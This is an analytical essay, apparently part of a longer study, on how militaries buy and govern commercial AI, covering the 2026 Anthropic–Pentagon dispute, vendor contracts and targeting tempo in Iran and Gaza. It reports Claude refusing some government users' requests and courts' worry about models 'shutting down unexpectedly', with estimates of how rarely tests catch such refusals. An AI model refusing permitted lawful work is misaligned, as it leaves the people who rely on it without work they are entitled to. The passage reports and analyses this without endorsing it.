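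Hosting a model only in the cloud doesn't prevent its use in decision support, because headquarters software can run from the cloud. OpenAI argues that cloud-only hosting does keep its models from powering fully autonomous weapons, which need a model on an "edge" device, such as a computer inside a drone. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a case close to the boundary between the two uses. One successful entry in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, led by the software company Applied Intuition, planned to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions. A person would still give the order, but a mistranslation could send the drones to the wrong place.

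Commanders would benefit more from terms that require the provider to disclose known weaknesses, give notice of updates and name someone who must answer questions. The July 2025 agreements make a start on this. According to The Intercept, engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to take part in tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, where an officer could describe a planned use and hear what might go wrong.

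Harper reports that the October 2026 guidance, which implements Trump's 2025 order against "woke" AI, gives contracting staff templates for demanding documents from vendors and making those documents part of the contract. Staff could use the same procedure to ask for error rates by terrain or a list of untested conditions, although the guidance has a different purpose. The order itself requires language models to "acknowledge uncertainty" when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which targeting officers need them to do.

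### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A provider that hosts a customer's data may know very little about how the customer uses it. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had stored a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Their sources said intelligence from the calls had helped the army prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

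Three months earlier, Microsoft had announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report it began a second review with outside lawyers. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions but kept other contracts with Israel.

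Microsoft reached this conclusion from its own business records. It did not read the customer's files, because it promises customers that their data will stay private. That promise is reasonable, and few armed forces would use a cloud without it. But because of the promise, Microsoft went for years without knowing that it had a reason to cut off the unit, although it had the power to do so.

The company withdrew about seven weeks after the first report. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands. The company ended its own part in the surveillance, which may have been its main aim, but the surveillance probably continued.

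The use came to light through journalists and their sources inside the organisations, rather than through any contractual channel. Providers can't rely on such disclosures about a classified American system, because a source could go to prison for talking. A provider could instead ask a customer to declare the purpose of any unusually large store of data and have auditors with security clearance check a sample. An intelligence unit might well refuse, but the provider would then learn something about the customer before signing the contract.

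### Who should set the limits

Toh and Mullins quote the Pentagon's Emil Michael as saying that the rules of the US military can't be "in the hands of one private company". The argument is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, and a commander can face trial for an unlawful attack. A technology executive answers to neither voters nor a chain of command, so a company's limit on military use gives an unelected person a veto, even if the public supports the limit.

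Contract terms and technical safeguards also affect whether a military staff can rely on software it has planned an operation around. If the provider can switch the software off, or the model may refuse a lawful request, the staff has to plan for that as it would for a power failure.

The opposing view is that developers know where their products fail and that no company has to sell to the military. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued in February 2026 that the government's procurement powers are not meant to force a company to accept terms it has rejected. On this view, a company that declines a use has no veto over the government, because the government can buy from a competitor or build its own system. Companies already choose which military work to accept. Google withdrew from the same $100 million drone-swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to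 a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware, and two months later agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified work.

A provider may limit the use of its model for technical or moral reasons. "Our model confuses ambulances with military trucks" is a technical claim, which the Pentagon can test and which may stop being true after the next update. "We don't want our model used for domestic surveillance" is a moral position. A developer's expertise gives it special authority on technical questions but not on moral ones, though a company needs no expertise to decline a sale. Providers would make their warnings easier to accept by keeping technical claims separate from moral positions.

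A buyer can go elsewhere if the provider discloses a limit before the sale, but has a real grievance if the provider adds one after 100,000 people have come to rely on the product. A contract could fix the limits at signing and require advance notice of any new ones, except when a fault makes the system dangerous to use.

Neither side's best argument fully fits the present situation. The case for leaving the matter to elected government is strongest when legislators set clear rules and can see how officials apply them, but Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. In practice, executive branch officials decide what "lawful" means. Competition can undermine company limits. Tillipman quotes Altman telling his staff to expect at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want".

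A company's exit does not necessarily change what the military does, since Project Maven continued without Google. On a Monday in April 2026, more than 560 Google employees published a letter against classified military work. Google signed its agreement to allow AI in that work at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

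### Contracts in place of law

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks both sides are asking too much of contracts. Unlike a statute, which follows public debate and applies to everyone, a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can rewrite it in private. OpenAI revised its surveillance terms within days of a public backlash, and Altman announced the change on social media.

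Contract terms are slow to enforce. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working during the dispute, and if it wins, it usually gets money. By then the military has used the product in the way the company objected to. Many AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract outside the main procurement rules. Under these agreements, the company has only the dispute procedures and termination rights it negotiated.

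Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) adds that agencies most often buy AI as an ordinary commercial product, on commercial terms that give the vendor yet another set of rights. Two commanders could therefore use the same model under different rules without knowing it.

Terminating a contract is a poor remedy because it removes the whole product and cannot undo a use that has already happened. A company may not even have that option. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

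The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* presents procurement as more promising, arguing that governments can use it to turn legal and policy aims into specific technical requirements, and so influence a system's design before anyone deploys it. This is compatible with most of Tillipman's criticism. A government can make keeping logs or reporting error rates a condition of payment and check that the supplier complies, but a supplier has no comparable power to restrain the government, especially when it can't see what the government is doing.

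Contract terms can also be opened to public comment. The GSA's early draft for civilian agencies would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". After comments, a revised version in June dropped that licence and required the government to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The agency has since finalised the text, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon could likewise publish its standard clauses for comment without revealing how any unit uses the software.

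### Keeping models replaceable

The Pentagon has responded to individual vendors' leverage by buying from many of them. It said its May agreements would "prevent AI vendor lock", as quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Hegseth's January strategy also requires modular systems, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help.

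Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, develop this idea. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six parts of a decision that AI supports:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model or reviewer handles each task
- when to upgrade a model or return to an older version
- what the system refuses, and when it refers a case to someone senior
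- the logs and records
- final approval of any action

A supplier can weaken this control without meaning to. It may build its own policies into a model, change the model in an update, or gain bargaining power because it could withdraw. It may also be the only party able to explain why the model refused something. Staff may adapt their habits to what the product does well.

Wei and Shu propose putting a layer of state-owned software between the models and the users. Models from different companies send their answers to it in a common format. The layer selects the model, applies the military's own restrictions, records the version and the request, and sends serious cases to a person. If one supplier leaves, the layer switches to another model or a simpler fallback while keeping the same rules and logs.

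The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and Wei and Shu keep the details of their design secret. Still, the proposal would solve a problem for headquarters staff, because an analyst could see which model produced an answer, and a commander warned about one model could switch it off without stopping the whole staff's work. The military would have to write and maintain the restrictions itself, which takes expertise it has been short of.

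However, models that use a common format can still behave differently, as Drinkall's simulated crises showed, so a staff that switches models has to learn a new set of weaknesses. Wei and Shu want the state to control when upgrades happen, which could let a headquarters test a new model first. By contrast, the Department of War's January strategy calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them.

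Replaceability may also affect what companies are willing to say. The Pentagon wants to be able to replace a provider quickly so that the provider has less power to impose its own moral limits. But a provider that knows it is easy to replace also has a reason to keep quiet about a fault that a competitor hasn't admitted. The Pentagon could counter this by requiring every supplier to report the same kinds of fault and by treating a failure to report as worse than the fault itself.

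## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

At the start of 2026 the Pentagon had only one large language model on its classified networks, Anthropic's Claude, and could not easily replace it. That winter the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over two limits on how the military could use the model. The dispute led to a blacklisting, two lawsuits and two conflicting rulings. During the dispute, someone at Anthropic reportedly asked a question about a military operation, and Pentagon officials took it as a sign that the company might be unreliable in the next one.

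### How Claude reached classified users

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Classified users had access to it through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, according to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026). Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out most of the undisputed facts about the arrangement.

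From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce this policy by technical means or see what users typed. A monitor inside Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. To find out whether a customer was respecting the two prohibitions, the company had to ask someone, and it already held regular check-ins with Palantir.

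The limits caused little trouble at first. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

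Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which is a technical claim. On surveillance, the company believed that AI allowed practices that existing law was not written to address, which is mostly a legal and moral argument. In a January email, Amodei told the Pentagon's Emil Michael that the proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so an official could fairly wonder whether better test results would have changed the company's position.

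### The missile hypothetical

In early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles if they were flying towards the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) contains conflicting accounts of Amodei's answer. Michael later gave a sworn account of a meeting on 4 December, which seems to be the same conversation.

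| Who gave the account | What Anthropic's answer was | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People familiar with the administration | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack | Anonymous, to a reporter |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception | Sworn, after Anthropic had sued |
| People familiar with Anthropic's view | The company offered an exception for missile defence | Anonymous, to a reporter |
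| An Anthropic spokesman | The claim about seeking permission is "patently false", and every draft contract allowed missile defence | Company statement, unsworn |

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Amodei could have said in the meeting that the company would consider exceptions by telephone, while the written drafts already allowed missile defence. The drafts are easier to check than anyone's memory, because the two men exchanged contract language by email until 4 March. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. According to Albergotti, Amodei also told Hegseth in February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

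Whatever Amodei said, relying on a call to the company during an attack would be a bad arrangement. The officer on duty might have only minutes, and would have to find someone at the company with both the authority to grant an exception and the clearance to hear why it was needed. That person would know less about the attack than the officer and would almost certainly say yes, so the call would delay the decision without improving it.

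The contract would also have to say whether the officer may go ahead if nobody at the company answers the call. If so, the company's approval is not required, but if not, the country's missile defence depends on someone at the company answering the phone.

A written exception avoids the call, but the parties have to agree on its scope in advance. Anthropic's phrase, "missile defense and similar uses", clearly covers shooting down a missile. It is less clear whether it covers bombing a launcher that is about to fire, or letting the software choose which launcher to hit first. Officers and developers could work through cases like these in peacetime, when an hour's disagreement does no harm.

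Anthropic's limit was also only contractual. An officer who ignored it would have faced a dispute with a supplier afterwards, but the software would have kept working unless Claude refused the task. The appeals court later gave a lot of weight to the possibility of such a refusal.

### The question about the Maduro raid

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* reports, citing two sources, that the military used Claude during the operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. Albergotti thinks it played no meaningful role, and says language models usually make up only 10 to 20 per cent of a customised Palantir application.

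Soon afterwards, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive during one of the companies' regular check-ins. According to Albergotti, the executive concluded that Anthropic disapproved of the raid, was alarmed that the company might resist the use of its technology in an operation, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false and said it had not discussed the matter with any industry partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

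Official versions of the question became more serious over time. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, and that the question suggested the company "might not approve if it was". By March, Michael was telling the court in San Francisco that an Anthropic executive had questioned whether the use was proper. In September the federal appeals court in Washington described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation. None of these accounts quotes the Anthropic official.

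Anthropic's denial does not rule out a conversation. An engineer could have asked a technical question about how Claude had performed, and a listener could have heard disapproval in it. Lin noted that the government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, law or morality, or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and in his own memo he described it as clearly permitted under Palantir's terms with the company. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it blacklisted Anthropic, that the company had no objection.

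Palantir was not a neutral messenger. If part of its product stopped working, Palantir, as the integrator, would have had to explain why to its customer. Albergotti points out that it also declines on principle to control how the US government uses its technology. An executive who thinks suppliers should stay out of such decisions is probably quicker to take a question as an objection.

### From ultimatum to blacklisting

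On 12 January Hegseth said in a speech that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He met Amodei on 24 February, and his deputy, the Pentagon's top lawyer and other senior officials also attended. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, Hegseth raised the Palantir story, and Amodei denied that Anthropic had voiced any such concern.

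In the same meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the undisputed account in Lin's order. He gave the company until about five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Lin saw a contradiction in threatening to treat Anthropic as both dangerous and essential.

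Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He also said that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

At 3:47 on Friday afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

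Some negotiation continued after Michael signed a memo on 2 March describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government argued in court that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish the company for its public statements. Lin concluded instead that some officials were working on a deal while others prepared a public punishment.

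### Replacing Claude during a war

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's post. Maven reportedly still ran Claude, so the Pentagon was relying in combat on a supplier it had just declared a danger. Trump had threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

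Officials knew that replacing Claude would be hard. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them," one told Axios before the February meeting. xAI had recently signed a contract to put Grok on classified systems, but it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. Google and OpenAI were still in talks. One source told Axios that Claude seemed to be ahead of its rivals in several military uses, including offensive cyber operations.

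Approving a replacement also takes time. According to Lin's order, cloud companies and the Pentagon test every new Claude model before operational use. A competitor's model presumably needs the same checks. Contractors had to find out where they had used Claude in their products, and trade associations told the court that some would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In September, around the deadline, Maven had switched to other models, but the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last of its classified work by October.

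Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Lin found no evidence explaining why the government would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. An official might answer that a refusal does less damage during a search for software flaws than during a military strike.

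### Two laws and two rulings

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The table compares the rulings.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
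| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Late notice to Anthropic | Violated its right to a hearing | Lawful, given the need for speed |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's whole rationale rested on Michael's four-page memo. The memo warned of hidden backdoors and said that Anthropic could try to disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once a customer has deployed it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on a lack of trust.

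Lin asked where that distrust had come from. The memo included a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

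A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He noted that Anthropic admits training restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". He also noted that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

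According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that the company might have no remote switch, but replied that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber" and will eventually need a new version, which Anthropic will have trained. The majority also thought Hegseth could reasonably make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Reuters quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

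Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and so covers only deliberate and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her conclusion that the law does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning seems justified, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests and the majority's definition does not exclude them. A secretary would still have to find that a designation was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

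The two courts also viewed Claude's past refusals differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. This was presumably one of the occasions the majority had in mind. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, with its stricter safeguards, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

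Lin also asked why the Pentagon's own tests would not reveal an unwanted change in a new model. Those tests might well miss a change that rarely affects the model's output. If a model wrongly refused one mission request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical requests would have about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding no wrongful refusals. The majority's concern about new versions is therefore reasonable, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

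The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest it had different threats in mind.

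Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the second designation remains in force.

### The best argument on each side

The Pentagon argues that a military staff must be able to rely on its software when planning. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on. This argument does not depend on anyone at Anthropic having bad intentions. Even a limit that exists only on paper burdens officers who intend to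 honour it, because they have to work out during an operation whether it applies.

Anthropic's best argument is that it was open with its customer. The two limits had always been in its terms, it explained why it wanted them, and it offered to help the Pentagon stop using its model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. If the government treats a supplier that discloses a weakness as a potential saboteur, other suppliers have a reason to disclose less.

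Albergotti compares Anthropic unfavourably with a fighter jet maker, which might warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but would not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison supports both sides. Amodei's warning that Claude could not reliably run autonomous weapons resembles the jet maker's. But Anthropic also wanted a binding promise, and its limit on surveillance was not based only on reliability.

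Both arguments are consistent with the Pentagon ending the contract, which Anthropic accepted it could do. They differ on how much further the Pentagon could go. The majority reasoned that if the Pentagon only ended the contract, Claude could come back inside contractors' products, with the same risk of refusal. That reasoning justifies keeping Claude out of military systems, but it gives much less support to Hegseth's order of 27 February that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

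### Why the question did so much damage

The Maduro question probably didn't cause the break by itself. The Pentagon had demanded months before the raid that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the missile conversation had already angered Michael. His memo lists Anthropic's terms, its supposed "approval role" and its statements to the press before it mentions the question. But several people who were briefed told Albergotti that the exchange with Palantir led to the break, and the appeals court later used the episode to support its ruling.

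The Pentagon wanted to know whether Claude would be available for the next operation, but there was no agreed way to interpret a question from Anthropic about the previous one. A developer may ask how its model performed because it wants to fix errors, check that a customer is keeping to the contract, or object. Officials who already suspected Anthropic of wanting a veto could easily assume it was objecting. If the company had put the question and its reason for asking in writing, and sent a copy to the Maven programme office, the Pentagon would at least have had the exact wording.

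A direct line between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have been of limited help. Amodei and Michael were already exchanging emails, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the raid, but Michael's memo still cited the question. By then, Michael may have given more weight to Palantir's report of a private conversation than to what Anthropic said once it knew its contracts were at risk.

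The same words were more alarming because the Pentagon depended on a single supplier. If a second model had already been approved for classified work, a planner who heard that Anthropic might object could have switched to it. Anthropic, meanwhile, estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, which made it harder for the company to withdraw without protest.

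The appeals ruling may discourage such questions in future. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. A cautious lawyer at an AI company might now tell engineers not to ask Palantir how their model performed in a raid, even if they need the answer to correct the model's mistakes.

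## How operational tempo limits consultation

An engineer's warning can change a strike only if someone has time to consider it. Operational tempo, the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions, therefore limits all communication between commanders, technical advisers and companies, however capable the people involved. The 2026 war with Iran has been the hardest test of that communication so far, because US forces relied on Maven to strike at great speed.

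### What the Iran figures mean

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day from the book *Project Maven*.

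These numbers may measure different things. A staff can rank a target without striking it, or strike it more than once. The campaign averaged 342 strikes a day, so 5,000 strikes in one day would have been nearly two-fifths of the campaign's total. The 5,000 figure more likely refers to how many targets the staff and software can process.

A rate of 1,000 targets a day means one every 86 seconds. Suppose that a proper review takes ten minutes. The number of teams that must be working at any moment is

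targets per day × minutes per review ÷ 1,440,

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The last column of the table assumes that each team has two people, perhaps an analyst and a lawyer, and that they work in three shifts.

| Targets per day | One every | Teams at work | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 342 | 253 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 7 | 42 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 35 | 210 |

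The exercise cell of about 20 people could not have staffed seven such teams around the clock, even with no other duties.

Seven teams would also be too few in practice. They would be busy more than 99 per cent of the time and have almost no spare capacity when several targets arrived together. In the standard queueing model, where targets arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the average wait would eventually reach nearly three hours. With nine teams, it would be about two minutes. A headquarters that staffs only for the average workload will fall behind, and its reviewers will feel pressure to skip steps.

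None of this shows how long anyone spent on a particular target in Iran. Teams work in parallel, so a force that strikes every 86 seconds may have spent an hour on each decision. Planners also prepare many targets before a war, sometimes years ahead. If they had prepared 800 of the 1,000 targets in advance, two teams could have given the other 200 a full ten-minute review on the day.

The 800 old files would still need a last check, because a building can change hands or use after an analyst writes the file. At five minutes each, the checks would raise the number of teams needed to five. If 1 per cent of the files were out of date, the check would be the last chance to find those eight.

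Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a New Yorker report that a person needed four clicks in Maven to go from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks does not show how long the person thought between them, if at all. To find out, an investigator would need to know when each reviewer opened and closed each file, and how many targets they rejected. Even those records would need careful reading, since reviewers might reject very few targets because the proposed ones were sound.

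### The school in Minab

One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says about 120 children were killed. In April, Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* gave a toll of 155, which may include adults.

The cause is less clear. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

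Kamien's proposal to put expiry dates on target entries would address the familiar problem of outdated intelligence. The reported warnings may point to a more serious problem with communication inside a headquarters. The inquiry needs to establish who gave the warnings, whether they reached anyone who could have stopped the strike, and how specific they were, since a general complaint about old databases calls for a different remedy from a message that named the building.

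Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This could be true even if the reports about old intelligence are accurate, because software can work as its makers intended and still display an outdated record. Even then, it would be unclear whether the screen showed the record's age, and whether Palantir or the military was responsible for showing it.

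According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. His not knowing is plausible, since Anthropic could not see what users typed into its government model. But it means that the people best able to look for a fault in Claude don't know whether there is one.

The inquiry may not settle the matter either. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* says that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If the staff kept no better records in 2026, investigators may have to rely on what tired people remember about one of a thousand targets.

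The Pentagon has not published any finding that the pace of the campaign contributed to the error. Rushed staff have less time for a final check, but a wrong entry can also go uncorrected for years when staff have plenty of time.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine into Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to these sources, officers early in the war often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew that about 10 per cent of the markings were wrong.

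In a statement to the Guardian, the army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules, and that each strike requires an assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm.

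The army and the officers directly disagree about what Lavender did, but they may be describing different things when they discuss review times. The army set out what its procedures require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. The written procedures don't establish that people followed them in the first weeks of the war. The accounts of six anonymous officers also can't establish how common the 20-second check was, and it may have been only one of several checks. The army has published no timing records that would show how long reviews took in practice.

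One officer's account suggests that workload does not fully explain why the checks were so short. The officer spent 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens every day. At that rate, 50 checks take about 17 minutes. Two minutes each would have taken an hour and 40 minutes, which an officer could probably have found even with many other duties. If the account is accurate, somebody had decided that a longer check wasn't worth the time.

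### The case for speed

A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so a ten-minute review could give it time to kill the people it is targeting. Faster analysis can also protect civilians on the side striking the launcher, or under the missile's path.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stricter limits, accepts that there is a serious case for AI-enabled autonomy in military systems. AI can process information at a scale and speed that no human team can match, which helps a force to observe, orient, decide and act (the OODA loop) faster than its enemy. Defense Secretary Hegseth made a similar argument to senators in April, listing "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

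A war against a major power would increase the pressure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system designed for counter-insurgency would be much use against China, where the pace and scale would be different. An officer who spent days watching one house in Afghanistan could not give the same attention to thousands of ships, radars and launchers. However, many of those targets would be easier to recognise than an insurgent in a crowd, so a shorter review would not necessarily be worse.

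### What extra time is for

Stewart and Hinds (2023), of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue in *Algorithms of war* that a slower tempo often protects civilians. For this reason, armed forces already use "tactical patience", deliberately waiting before they strike. Extra time lets both the people and the system see more, and it gives the people a better understanding and more options.

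Analysts study the "pattern of life" around a target, including who lives there, when children leave for school, and which vehicles come and go. With computers, staff can process a day's video in minutes, but recording it still takes a day. Older footage is a poor substitute when people's habits have just changed.

Staff also come to understand a plan while working on it. A staff that receives a finished plan from software hasn't argued over the alternatives, and may not realise which assumption matters most. With more time, the commander can bring up another aircraft with a smaller weapon, warn residents, or decide not to attack, and civilians can take shelter or leave.

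Stewart and Hinds cite the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians during the evacuation. The commander of Central Command said that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Recordings from before the Taliban takeover would not have helped much, because the takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

The Kabul strike also shows that more time does not necessarily prevent mistakes. The drone crews had followed the car for about eight hours. The Air Force inspector general later blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Once the staff believed that the driver was preparing an attack, they could interpret ordinary errands as part of the preparation. An outsider allowed to challenge that belief might have helped more than another hour of video.

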